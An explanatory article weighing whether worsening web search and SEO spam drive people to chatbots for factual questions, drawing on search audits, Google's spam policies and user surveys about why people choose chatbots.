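# Does worsening web search push people to chatbots for factual questions?

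## How web search, SEO spam and chatbot answers work

A web search engine, such as Google, Bing or Yahoo, takes a typed query and returns a ranked list of links to web pages. "Conventional search" here means a search that works this way. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a conversational program built on a large language model, a system that learns patterns from an enormous body of writing and uses them to produce text. It gives a written answer to a factual question, sometimes with links. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) reports that four years later its maker, OpenAI, put the number of ChatGPT requests that trigger a web search at one-fifth of Google's volume.

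Many people say that users are moving to chatbots because web search has got worse. They argue that the web has filled with pages that are of little use to readers and were made mainly to rank high and earn money from visits, and that people who have to wade through them to look up a simple fact give up and ask a chatbot. These pages are usually called SEO spam, after search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of getting websites to rank higher in search results. Not all SEO is spam, and Google publishes guides to it.

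This explanation combines several claims. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how search engines and chatbots answer questions, and of who earns money in the process.

### How a search engine finds and ranks pages

Google's guide for website owners divides search into crawling, indexing and serving. Because there is no central registry of web pages, Google runs programs called crawlers, which fetch pages it already knows about and follow their links to new ones. Site owners can also submit a list of their pages. During indexing, Google's software analyses the text, images and video on each page, groups pages with similar content, picks the most representative page in each group and stores the information in the index, a database spread over thousands of computers. Many pages never reach the index, and Google gives low quality as one common reason. In the serving stage, when somebody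 types a query, the search engine finds matching pages in the index and orders them by relevance and quality, using hundreds of factors that can include the searcher's location, language and device.

The order of search results matters because so many pages can match a query and hardly anyone looks past the first few. Google states in its ranking principles, reproduced in *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles, Feedback* (Schwartz, 2026), that a single query can have hundreds, thousands or even millions of possible matches. Google sells advertisements on the results page, but it does not accept payment for a higher rank among the organic (unpaid) results, so an owner who wants the top organic place has to make the page score well.

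Ranking software cannot directly measure whether a page will help the person who opens it, so it relies on measurable features that helpful pages tend to have. People can fake most of these features, and Google's spam policies list many of the methods. People buy and sell links because links from other sites can count in a page's favour. They stuff pages with keywords because the words on a page indicate its subject. Established sites also have a standing that new ones lack, so people buy expired web addresses and fill them with different content (one of Google's examples is casino content on a former elementary school's site), or they place a "best casinos" page on a medical site.

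### How a high rank turns into money

Publishers make money from visits mainly through advertising and affiliate commissions. Display advertisements are the banners and images that appear on other companies' websites, and they bring in more when more people open the page. An affiliate link leads to a shop and carries a tag that identifies the publisher. If the reader buys something, the shop pays the publisher a commission. For instance, the technology site Android Authority prints a notice above articles such as Kerns's *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (2026) saying that its affiliate links may earn it a commission.

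Neither kind of income makes a page spam. Google's policies allow affiliate pages that offer original reviews, rigorous testing or useful price comparisons. They forbid "thin affiliation", where the publisher copies product descriptions and reviews from the merchant and adds nothing.

Google's guide to AI features uses the example query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". Suppose two people publish answers to it. A retired groundskeeper writes one long page about what worked on which soil over thirty years. A site operator who has never owned a lawn publishes a separate page for each of three phrases that people type: "best herbicides for lawns", one about getting rid of weeds without chemicals and one about preventing them. Each page has its phrase in the title, a few hundred words of reworded common advice, advertisements between the paragraphs and affiliate links to weedkiller. For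 any one of these phrases, the operator's page matches the wording more closely than the groundskeeper's, and having several pages gives the operator more chances of appearing in search results. Google says its systems can now recognise a relevant page without an exact match, which should shrink the operator's advantage but does not remove the incentive to try.

The income from such a page is the number of people who search for the phrase, times the share who click on the page, times the average earnings per visit. Rank affects the share who click. In a hypothetical case, a phrase draws 200 searches a month, one searcher in ten clicks on the page, and each visit earns two cents. The page then earns 40 cents a month, or $4.80 a year. That wouldn't support a careful writer, but an operator who produced ten thousand such pages at a dollar each would spend $10,000 and take in $48,000 in the first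 year. Reader satisfaction affects income only through rank, purchases or return visits. Any fall in the cost of writing makes it worthwhile to create pages for rarer phrases, and language models have lowered that cost a good deal.

Google forbids the operator's method as scaled content abuse, which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, "no matter how it's created". In its guide to AI features, it also warns specifically against creating a page for every variation of a query. But the rule depends on the publisher's purpose, which a reader cannot see on the page. The groundskeeper's page might have affiliate links too. Measurement is needed to find out how many pages like the operator's reach the top results despite the rules.

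### The two ways a chatbot answers

A chatbot can answer the lawn question without consulting any page. Before release, its developers train the language model on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. What the model learns about weeds is spread through those numbers and blends many gardening pages, good and bad. An answer from training therefore comes with no dependable record of which page a statement came from, and it cannot cover events later than the training text. SEO spam in the collection can affect what the model learns, although developers first use quality filters to remove unwanted pages.

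The other way is retrieval, in which the system searches the web when the user asks a question and the model writes an answer from passages of the pages found. A system that does this is called AI search. The industry also uses the term "grounding", and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining grounding*, contrasts an answer that rests on retrievable documents with one that rests on "the statistical residue of training". Shi and colleagues note that retrieval lets answers include newly published information, but that only some ChatGPT sessions use it. So two people who both "asked ChatGPT" may have received answers produced in different ways, and what was on the web that day may have affected one answer more than the other.

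*Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a document in which Google describes its own version. According to the document, the system starts from the ranked results for the query, checks that they are relevant and passes snippets of them to the model. The model may also run several related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. It then writes the response and links to pages that support it. The operator's three lawn phrases come from Google's own examples of fan-out queries, so the operator's pages match the model's searches as well as they match a person's.

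All of this uses the same ranking and spam-blocking systems as ordinary Google results. A weedkiller page that gets past those systems can reach the AI answer, and a page they catch is kept out of both the answer and the ordinary results. An AI search product with a different index could do better or worse. Some publishers already change their content so that AI search will cite or recommend it, which is called generative engine optimisation. Google says in its guide that many of the usual tricks are useless. But PPC Land reported that on 15 May 2026 the company amended its documentation to clarify that its spam policies also cover AI-written responses.

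Spam may also do a different kind of harm when a model processes it. If a padded page contains one correct sentence, a model that extracts it saves the reader time. But if the sentence is wrong, the reader gets the error without the pop-ups and sales talk that might have made them doubt it.

### AI Overviews and AI Mode

Google now offers two features that fall between a list of links and a chatbot. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear on some results pages, with the ordinary results still available below. AI Mode is a conversational interface that answers in text and accepts follow-up questions. In June 2026, Google reported in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had over one billion.

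Google has been connecting search more closely to AI Mode. Since May 2026, according to Google's *A new era for AI Search*, people have been able to ask a follow-up question in an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode with the context intact. In August, Kerns reported that some desktop overviews were opening fully expanded, with an "Ask anything" box that leads to AI Mode. By late November, the AI Mode button on Google's home page switched the whole interface back and forth (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*).

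Google has added model-written answers to its search page, which complicates any count of people "leaving search for AI". Someone who types a question into the same Google box and reads one of these answers may not have decided to stop using search.

### The bargain between search engines and websites

Search engines copy web pages when they crawl them. Website owners put up with this because the engines sent back readers, who saw advertisements, bought things or subscribed. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* compares the older Google to a directory that gave out the address of an answer, and calls visiting that address the business model of the open web. A visit that starts from a link in a search engine or chatbot is called a referral. Shi and colleagues note that referrals can also bring contributors, which matters to sites whose readers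 write the content.

This bargain between site owners and search engines was informal and always unequal. Owners could use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away, but those who barred Google's crawler disappeared from Google's results. Some searches also brought sites no visits. In a zero-click search, the user doesn't click on any result, for example because the results page itself displays the weather.

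AI answers change the exchange between websites and search engines, because readers can get what a page offers without visiting it. Google's first remedy was a robots.txt setting called Google-Extended, which lets a site refuse the use of its pages for training Gemini models and for grounding answers in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, Google's platform for developers. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the setting does not keep a site out of AI Overviews or AI Mode. In June 2026 Google began testing a separate switch for those features with some British website owners, and that same month Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered it to provide such an opt-out within nine months. Using the switch does not lower a site's rank in ordinary results, but a site that opts out gets no visits from the AI features. Its owner must therefore choose between letting Google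 use its pages in AI answers in the hope of clicks and giving up those visits.

### The claim in five links

The complaint about spam and chatbots, together with the worries that usually accompany it, comes to five statements:

1. The quality of search results has fallen.
2. The fall makes people switch to chatbots.
3. The spam reaches chatbots anyway, through training data or retrieved pages.
4. Publishers lose income when answers replace visits, and so they produce less.
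5. People accept the answers without checking them.

Each of these claims could be true or false regardless of the others. Search could have got worse while people leave it for some other reason, or people could leave because they wrongly believe it has got worse. Publishers could lose income even if every search result were excellent, since a good answer on the results page replaces a visit to the publisher's site. The habit of not checking answers does little harm when the answers are right.

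The link between falling search quality and switching to chatbots is the hardest to establish because it is causal. People are pushed if they switch because search has become worse, and pulled if they switch because chatbots are good or convenient. A man who opens ChatGPT in irritation after closing his third page of weedkiller advertisements has been pushed, because he would have kept using search if it had stayed as good as it once was. His neighbour was content with her search results but prefers to describe her shady garden and her dog, and then ask what to do in October. She has been pulled, because she would have switched anyway. Many people will have felt some of both, and either cause would produce the same record of fewer searches and more chatbot sessions. Google's guide gives a pull account, in which people are "increasingly gravitating" to AI, but the company has an obvious interest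 in that explanation. People who blame spam may be repeating an explanation they have heard.

SEO spam, machine-written text and false text overlap, but they are different things. Google (2023) says in its guidance on AI-generated content that people wrote a wave of mass-produced pages about ten years earlier, that automation has long produced useful sports scores, weather forecasts and transcripts, and that misinformation occurs in both human and AI writing. 9to5Google reported that Google limited the use of satire and users' posts in AI Overviews after they gave a run of odd and erroneous answers in May 2024. A joke on a forum is false if a reader takes it literally, even though a person wrote it and wasn't trying to rank in search results. The operator's weedkiller pages, by contrast, might be tedious and machine-written but entirely correct. Counting affiliate links in search results,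 or estimating how much of the web is machine-written, therefore doesn't measure how much of the text is false.

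## What audits of search results show about quality

To find out whether search results have got worse, somebody would have to run the same searches over many years and judge the results by the same standard. The closest anyone has come is a study that followed product searches for about a year. Most other audits cover a few days or weeks, and those on factual questions are mostly about health.

### A year of searches for the "best" product

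Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, made the first systematic study of the complaint that search is getting worse. They created 7,392 queries by putting the word "best" in front of product categories from two public lists. The queries ranged from typical searches like "best headphones" to rare ones like "best anvils". For each query, they collected the first 20 organic results from Bing, from DuckDuckGo (whose results were extremely similar to Bing's) and from Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They collected 6.6 million results in total, on 24 August 2022 and then about every two weeks from 26 October 2022 to 19 September 2023.

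As a baseline, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that covers a fixed archive of 200 million popular pages. ChatNoir scores a page mainly by how often the query words appear in it. Nobody earns money from a high rank on ChatNoir, so site owners have no reason to design pages for it.

Software then counted the affiliate links on every page by comparing each link with the address patterns of nine large affiliate networks. It also looked for signs of optimisation in the page's headings, layout, length and web address. One of its measures of text quality was the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The dog chased the cat" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8. Repetitive text has a lower ratio.

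The two main authors also sorted the most frequent sites by hand. They classed a site as spam if it had seemingly generated product lists and no genuine editorial content. Review farms also mass-produced low-effort reviews, but had some superficial editorial content.

| Search engine | Pages with affiliate links | Frequent sites that were spam | Frequent sites that were review farms |
|---|---|---|---|
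| Google (via Startpage) | 29% | 9% | 16% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% | 15% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% | 15% |
| ChatNoir (baseline) | 18% | 3% | 10% |

Only 2.35% of pages in the whole web archive had affiliate links. The researchers write in the paper's abstract that most search results contain affiliate marketing, but they counted it in under half of the results on every engine.

Google returned more pages with affiliate links than ChatNoir partly because it returned more reviews, which tend to carry such links. Reviews made up about 54% of Google's results and 39% of ChatNoir's. Somebody who types "best headphones" presumably wants reviews, so Google's results were better in this respect.

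Pages near the top also had more affiliate links. The correlation between rank and the average number of links was −0.99, where −1 would mean a perfectly straight decline from first place to twentieth. But each average covers many thousands of pages, and individual pages varied so much that the researchers could not predict a page's rank from its links. The correlation also does not mean that Google rewards affiliate links, since publishers who earn commissions have the money and the motive to optimise their pages for search.

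### What changed during that year

On affiliate spam, the researchers concluded that Google's results "seem to have improved to some extent" since the start of the study, although the paper's title makes it easy to cite as proof that Google has got worse. They judged that spam would most likely come in waves, as search engines and spammers took turns adjusting their methods, rather than show a lasting rise or fall.

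The waves are clearest among the pages with the most affiliate links. Bevendorff and colleagues tracked the number of affiliate links that only one page in twenty exceeded. On Google this number dropped sharply after September 2022 and fell again with ranking updates in February and April 2023, but affiliate pages slowly recovered in between. Spam sites usually disappeared soon after an update. Review farms lasted longer, and some that vanished later returned. On Bing the same number fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though from a much higher level, and the researchers couldn't tell whether Microsoft had acted against affiliate pages or simply benefited from Google's updates. At the end of August 2023, Google also began to rank at least some affiliate pages lower.

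The type-token ratio, which is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, fell steadily in the results of all three search engines. Bevendorff and colleagues took this as a sign that the content may not have improved even where there was less affiliate spam. This is weaker evidence than the link counts. Long texts have lower ratios than short ones because they repeat common words more, so the ratio would also fall if pages merely got longer. Clear instructions may also repeat terms on purpose.

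Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* did report the improvement, and compared the contest to a game of Whac-A-Mole. It also noted that the study ended before Google's November 2023 reviews update, and that Google would stop announcing such updates. Without announced dates, researchers will find it harder to link a change in the results to an update.

The study also began too late to test much of the complaint about search. People were already complaining before August 2022, and the data can't show any decline before then. The data also end less than ten months after the release of ChatGPT, when mass production of text with language models was only getting started.

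### Health questions and other factual searches

Bevendorff and colleagues chose product reviews because they thought them particularly vulnerable, since publishers earn affiliate commissions when readers buy. Somebody who asks when the Suez Canal opened isn't about to buy anything, so a page that answers the question can earn money from advertisements but little from commissions. Many factual questions also have an obvious authority, such as an encyclopedia or a health agency, which a product such as an anvil lacks. The share of affiliate pages among factual results is therefore probably well below 29%.

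The most recent large audit of health searches, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), supports this. The researchers put 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. They mainly studied AI Overviews, but recorded the first five ordinary results for comparison. Nearly a third of the ordinary results they could read came from five institutions: the US National Institutes of Health (12.1%), the Cleveland Clinic (8.0%), the Mayo Clinic (5.8%), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (3.4%) and Britain's National Health Service (3.1%). The commercial health publishers WebMD and Healthline together supplied less than 3%.

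The questions came from a test set for chatbots and had a median length of 31 words, far longer than normal searches. Agnoli and colleagues also had to leave out the 14% of ordinary results that their software could not read. The software checked the rest for standard marks of credibility, though a page can have all of these and still be wrong. On average, 64% of the results for a question had a credentialed author or reviewer or came from a government or academic institution, but only 35% carried a disclosure statement about matters such as funding or advertising.

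In *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024) checked whether search results answered health questions correctly. They searched Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo for 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether evening primrose oil can help treat eczema. Software extracted an answer from each of the first 20 results. The engines got 50–70% right, with no significant difference between them. Most of the failures were pages that gave no clear yes or no. Among the pages that did answer, 80–90% were correct, and accuracy did not drop noticeably further down the list.

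Fernández-Pichel and colleagues then simulated two readers. The lazy one stopped at the first clear answer, after two pages or fewer on average. The diligent one collected three answers and chose the majority answer. This took four to six pages, and the resulting decisions were no better and sometimes worse. Neither reader had to read many pages to find an answer, although for a few questions the search results ran out first.

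These failures have little to do with spam. A careful article on eczema that discusses several oils without reaching a conclusion counts as a failure. It might send an impatient reader to a chatbot just as a page of advertisements would, and better spam filtering would not prevent that.

Commercial pages get prominent places in some health searches. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) covers 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. A featured snippet is a passage Google copies from one web page and displays above the ordinary results. Most came from health and wellness sites, but snippets linked to commercial sources more often than AI Overviews did.

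Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) covered a wider range of subjects in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, running 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. They scored the websites on Google's first page with a credibility scale that combines expert and public ratings of news sites, on which Reuters scores 1.000, *The New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The average first-page link scored 0.611, and links for health and science queries averaged slightly higher, at 0.645 and 0.633.

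These averages are hard to interpret because half the queries were about sport and the scale covered only 49% of the links. The scale also mostly rates whole websites, so a worthless page on a respected newspaper's site gets the newspaper's score.

### Programming questions

Programmers often look up small facts, so their searches are a useful test case. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) compares Google, Bing and the search function built into Apple's devices on 1,467 questions about the programming language Python. The report appeared in December 2025, but the searches date from October 2023. To get realistic questions, the researchers typed "python how to" into Google followed by every pair of letters, and kept the autocomplete suggestions.

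One audit measured how high search engines ranked Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer questions and vote on the answers, on the assumption that the best advice is usually there. Stack Overflow's average rank was 1.9 on Bing, 2.8 on Google and 3.6 on Apple. It ranked first in 61.2% of searches on Bing and 19.4% on Google.

This is a crude measure, as the researchers admit. Apple's most frequent top result was the official Python documentation, which is a reasonable source for programmers but counted against Apple. Apple also shows only three results, so the researchers assigned a rank of 4 whenever Stack Overflow was missing. The data cover a single month, so they cannot show a trend. The comparison is still useful alongside the product study, because Bing beat Google here but did much worse on affiliate spam, which shows that a search engine can be good at one kind of query and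 poor at another.

In the same report, the researchers suggest that programmers took to language models so quickly partly because Google kept sending them to little-known sites full of advertisements, where the useful line was buried in padding. Their evidence is their own experience and the unfamiliar names among Google's top sites. They did not measure padding or ask programmers why they had switched.

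### Machine-written pages in Google's top ten

A newer complaint is that text from language models has flooded the results. Law (2026), the marketing director of Ahrefs, a company that sells SEO tools, published figures on this in *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)*. Law started with a million pages from the top ten results of 100,000 searches in June 2026. Ahrefs had about 300,000 of these pages in its database, and about 150,000 of those had the minimum of 350 words that its AI detector needs. The detector, which Ahrefs also sells, estimates the percentage of a page's text that is machine-written.

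The average score, which is not the share of pages written by a machine, was 27.1% at position 1 and 30.9% at position 10. A few very high scores pull the average up, and the median page at position 1 scored 17.1%. Pages that scored 80% or more made up 8.4% of results at position 1 and 11.7% at position 10. In the top three positions, more than half of pages scored below 20%.

Machine-written text thus becomes slightly more common further down the list, whereas Bevendorff and colleagues found affiliate links concentrated at the top. The two studies used different queries in different years, but the contrast is another reason to treat machine-written text and spam separately. The detector's score only estimates whether a person or a machine wrote a page. Law, who works in the trade, believes that heavier use of AI usually goes with worse content and that this explains the lower ranks. That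 is a reasonable guess, but the study did not rate how useful any page was.

Law concedes that the detector makes errors. If it mistakes even a little human writing for machine text, some of the lower scores will be entirely due to error. The figures also come from one month, so they don't show how fast the share has grown. It must have grown a good deal since 2022, because very few people were publishing text from language models before then.

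### Google's spam policies and how it enforces them

Google defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into featuring content prominently. Automated systems do most of the detection. When necessary, a human reviewer looks at a site and can impose a penalty called a manual action. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or drop out of the results.

The automated systems run all the time, and one of them, SpamBrain, itself uses AI. When Google makes a notable improvement to them, it announces a "spam update". There were at least four in 2026:

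- The March update finished in under twenty hours, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google March 2026 Spam Update Unleashed (& Finished)* (2026). It did not target link spam or pages that borrow the reputation of another site.
- Search Engine Roundtable listed another update as complete on 26 June.
- A third began on 18 August. Schwartz (2026), in *Google August 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*, warned that such updates may also hit some innocent sites.
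- The September update took two weeks and ended on 8 October, while the previous few had needed only about two days, as Schwartz (2026) notes in *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out*.

Google also periodically changes its general ranking system in what it calls core updates. The latest came in November 2026. In *The Panda-Style Update Happened*, Taylor (2026) compares it to Panda, the 2011 Google update that first targeted low-quality sites on a large scale.

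This activity shows that Google is trying, but it is little evidence of how much spam remains. Frequent updates could mean that Google is gaining on spammers or that spammers keep finding new methods. Bevendorff and colleagues could tell that the effect of updates faded only because they kept collecting results between updates. They also complain that search companies reveal little about their work against spam.

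Google has recently had to loosen its site reputation policy in Europe, the rule against tricks like the casino page on a medical site. *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der EU-Kommission* (medianet, 2026) reports that publishers complained the policy cost them advertising income, and that the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act. The act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Since 30 August 2026, Google no longer applies the policy's manual demotions to results shown in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, according to *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026). It may still rank the casino page separately from the rest of the medical site, so that the page competes with other casino pages on its own merits.

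The publishers in this dispute do not regard their pages as spam, and spam is often hard to distinguish from legitimate content. Bevendorff and colleagues found that magazines were the most common newcomers among the top sites for product searches, often with a low-quality review section attached to a serious publication. When two researchers sorted the sites independently, most of their disagreements were about whether a site was a magazine, a review farm or spam.

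### Whether results have got worse over time

Finding a trend in search quality requires combining separate audits, but they used different measures. According to *The enshittification of online search?*, the last large academic comparison of search engines used 2,000 German queries and data from 2011. Human judges rated the results. The later audits counted affiliate links, rated websites or checked pages for named authors, so their findings can't be compared with the 2011 ratings.

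Even audits that use the same checklist can produce very different scores. *The Reliability Gap*, a small audit of web pages about the skin condition rosacea, uses four credibility criteria from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Its reviewers gave Google's pages an average of 3.7 out of 4. Agnoli and colleagues applied the same criteria with software, and their scores for Google's ordinary results add up to about 2 out of 4. The audits differed in their questions, judges and coding rules, so the gap between the scores doesn't show that quality collapsed.

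The scale used to rate credibility may even reverse a finding. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran 24,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and found that AI search showed significantly more low-credibility sources than traditional search. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in AI Overviews were more credible, on average, than the rest of the first page. They note that the earlier study sorted sites into broad classes, while theirs used a continuous score. The two studies also differed in their queries and dates.

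There is fairly good evidence that spam was common in product searches in 2022 and 2023, that it came and went, and that Google's results improved somewhat overall. For factual questions, nobody has comparable measurements of quality over time. The health audits make it hard to believe that spam has taken over the first page of results for medical searches, but those results could once have been even better, and Google is especially strict about health. The claim that search has worsened is therefore unproven for factual questions, though it may be true.

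People may also be annoyed by how hard it is to find the answer on a page, which these audits did not measure. Even on a reputable site with the right answer, a reader may have to close two pop-ups and scroll past six paragraphs to find it. *The enshittification of online search?* proposes timing how long people take to find the information they need. This would capture the delay caused by padding and clutter even when the page is accurate, and researchers could also use it to test chatbots.

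## What people say about why they ask chatbots

People may switch to chatbots because they believe search has got worse, whether or not it has. Pollsters can ask about that belief, which audits of search results cannot detect. Most surveys so far cover either what annoys people about search or what they like about chatbots, and hardly any cover why people switched.

### How many people use chatbots, and for what

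Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% said they ever use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and about 24% use one daily. Chatbot use was 66% among adults under 30 and 23% among those aged 65 and over.

In August 2024 the overall figure was 33%, but Pew asked then whether people had "ever used" a chatbot. That wording also counts people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so it should have produced a higher figure. The change in wording therefore probably doesn't explain the rise.

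Pew also asked users whether they ever use chatbots for particular purposes:

| Purpose | Share of chatbot users | Share of all US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 86% | 42% |
| Fun or entertainment | 51% | 25% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 48% | 24% |
| Medical advice | 42% | 20% |
| Diet and fitness information | 40% | 20% |
| News | 27% | 13% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 10% |
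| Companionship | 8% | 4% |

Searching for information is a broad category that includes both asking for the boiling point of ethanol and asking for help comparing pension plans. One such request is enough for someone to be counted in it.

Far fewer people use chatbots than search engines as their main way of looking things up. In a September 2025 survey of 1,500 US consumers by the consultancy Bain, 56% mostly or always used search engines and 16% mostly or always used chatbots (Thienpont, 2026, *Why Consumers Choose an AI Chatbot over a Search Engine*). YouGov's *How is AI changing the way people search for information?* (2026) draws on a survey of 2,000 US adults. According to EMARKETER's *AI search carves out a niche for direct answers*, 69% of the online searchers in that survey choose a search engine when they have a specific question, and 16% choose AI.

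British figures are similar. The polling company Yonder surveyed 4,189 UK adults for the consumer association Which? from 10 to 14 September 2025. Which?'s *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools* reports that 51% had used AI tools to search the internet in their personal lives, but only 24% did so at least a few times a week, compared with 82% for conventional search engines. Search engines may have an even larger lead for simple information. CCIA (2025), a technology industry association, quotes a smartphone survey by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority in which search engines accounted for about 88% when people wanted simple information on the web.

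Most chatbot users therefore seem to have started using chatbots without giving up search. The question is why they use a chatbot for some queries and not others.

### Complaints about search

Writers on search marketing often show public dissatisfaction with search by quoting a figure from a survey about the future of online communities. The technology site The Verge and its publisher, Vox Media, surveyed over 2,000 US adults in December 2024 with the research agency Two Cents Insights. The Verge's *The future of the internet is likely smaller communities* reports that 42% found search engines like Google were becoming less useful.

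Goodwin lists more of the results in *Survey*. Of the respondents, 66% said that information quality was deteriorating, making it difficult to find reliable sources, and 76% said that more than a quarter of Google's shopping results appeared to be sponsored or promoted. And 52% said they used "AI chatbots or alternative platforms (e.g., TikTok)" for information instead of Google.

These figures show that dissatisfaction was widespread but don't connect it with chatbots. The 52% includes anyone who looks for restaurants on TikTok and has never opened ChatGPT. The 66% concerns information in general, so respondents might have been thinking of social media. It also combines two complaints that a person could hold separately. Sponsored shopping results are advertisements, which have little to do with spam in the organic results or with looking up a fact.

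A later survey comes closer to the claim that bad search drives people away. Eight Oh Two, a marketing agency that helps companies appear in search results and AI answers, questioned 500 people in November 2025 and published the results in January 2026. Search Engine Land's *37% of consumers start searches with AI instead of Google* lists their main frustrations with search:

- having to open one link after another (40%)
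- too many ads, including paid results (37%)
- not finding a direct answer (33%)
- information that was repetitive or of poor quality (28%)

Search Engine Land writes that such frustrations are "pushing users toward AI first". MarComm News' *Consumers Are Abandoning Traditional Search Faster Than Brands Expect, New Study Finds*, which carries the agency's own announcement, states that all 500 respondents were active AI users and that 37% of them start their searches with AI. The complaints come from all the respondents, including the majority who do not usually start with AI, so they cannot be read as the 37%'s reasons for doing so. Respondents could also name a frustration with search without saying that it caused them to switch.

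Only the last of the four complaints is plainly about the quality of pages. People had to click through links even when search results were at their best. Careful pages can also fail to give a searcher a straight answer, as in the health audit by Fernández-Pichel and colleagues. So people could make the other three complaints even if search had never got worse.

The agency has an interest in the result because it sells services that help brands adapt to AI. Its president warns in the announcement that brands which have not adapted are "already losing visibility". The percentages may still be right, but the agency's interest is a reason to treat the causal claims about them with care.

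### Reasons for choosing a chatbot

Which? asked people why they had taken up each AI tool they had used, and gave them a list of reasons to choose from. The most common reason for every tool was that it was free. Of the 1,901 respondents who had used ChatGPT, 46% said they took it up because it was well known and 37% because they were curious. 34% of Copilot users said they knew the tool from work, and 27% of Gemini users said it was the default in an app they already had. The quality of search results was not a top reason for any tool, though 28% of ChatGPT users and 20% of Copilot users chose it.

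The question was about particular products, so this is weaker evidence for pull than it first appears. Google's search engine is also free and well known, so neither answer explains why somebody would choose ChatGPT over Google, though they may explain why that person chose ChatGPT over Claude. The 28% is also ambiguous, because it could include both people who were disappointed with Google and people who had no complaint about it but thought ChatGPT's answers were good.

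Bain compared the two more directly by asking consumers when they would use a chatbot instead of a search engine. The leading answers were making sense of a complex topic (53%), getting step-by-step instructions (47%), brainstorming (45%) and getting a quick factual answer (45%). These answers describe tasks rather than reasons, although the title of Thienpont's article includes the word "why". They suggest that people choose chatbots for tasks that a list of links handles badly. Quick factual questions fit this explanation less well, because search engines already answer many of them easily.

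In *Personality over Precision*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) asked about reasons for preferring ChatGPT to Google. They recruited Americans who had used both and told them the survey was about looking for information, not coding or creative writing. They analysed 173 responses, 113 from people who used both services daily and 60 from people who used Google daily but ChatGPT only weekly or monthly. Both groups most often chose ChatGPT's more personalised responses as a reason. Clearer answers came second for the people who used both daily, and speed on certain kinds of query mattered more to the others.

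In a separate question about design, the mainly-Google group chose ChatGPT's lack of advertisements more often than any other feature. Respondents who used both services daily tended to agree that they would prefer ChatGPT for its convenience even if it was sometimes wrong (an average of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5), while the mainly-Google group tended to disagree (2.4).

The survey is small, and it leaves out the people whose answers would be most relevant to the push explanation. Yazan and colleagues excluded people who used ChatGPT daily but not Google, because there were only nine of them. Those nine had come closest to abandoning conventional search, and they might have given different reasons.

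Interviews avoid some of the problems of fixed lists. The Competition and Markets Authority commissioned 58 interviews with British users of AI assistants in February and March 2025, which Thinks Insight & Strategy reported in *Exploring consumers' search behaviours* (2025). The interviewers said "look for" and "find" instead of "search for" to avoid steering people towards search engines. They also watched participants look things up on a shared screen and explain aloud what they were doing, because people often find it hard to say why they do something.

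Most participants first tried an assistant out of curiosity, often after hearing about it from a friend or colleague. After that, their choice of tool depended on habit and experience, how difficult the task seemed, how much a correct answer mattered, and whether the tool led to others such as maps and reviews. They used the assistant for "difficult" searches, meaning those that would otherwise take many pages and clicks. One man who wanted new music for himself and his son asked ChatGPT for musicians similar to JJ Cale and got a list in a single reply.

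For simple questions with one answer, such as the weather on a given day, the participants usually preferred a search engine, which conflicts with the popular claim about factual questions. Habits may have changed since early 2025. According to EMARKETER, 63% of the Americans in YouGov's 2026 survey who search with AI typically use an assistant to answer a question directly, compared with 29% who use it to compare options and 22% who use it to get plans and recommendations.

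None of the four influences is a decline in search results, but individual remarks came closer to describing one. One young man said that he might go to an AI assistant if an ordinary search did not give him what he needed. A failed search would then be what pushed him, but neither he nor the interviewers could know whether the same search would have succeeded ten years earlier.

### How the question shapes the answer

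The reasons people give in a survey depend partly on the options listed. Eight Oh Two listed complaints about search, and respondents chose them. Yazan and colleagues listed seven reasons for preferring ChatGPT, all of them strengths of ChatGPT, such as being easier to use or feeling more human. A respondent who was tired of spam in search results would have had to choose "Other" and write that in. Seven people chose "Other", and their comments mostly resembled the listed reasons.

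Both effects appear in the Eight Oh Two survey. Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, reports from the survey that 62% chose AI because it gives quick, summarised responses instead of "long lists of websites", while 28% complained of repetitive or low-quality information. The 28% figure could be cited as evidence of push. The 62% figure could be cited for pull, though it isn't purely a measure of pull, since the answer also criticises lists of websites.

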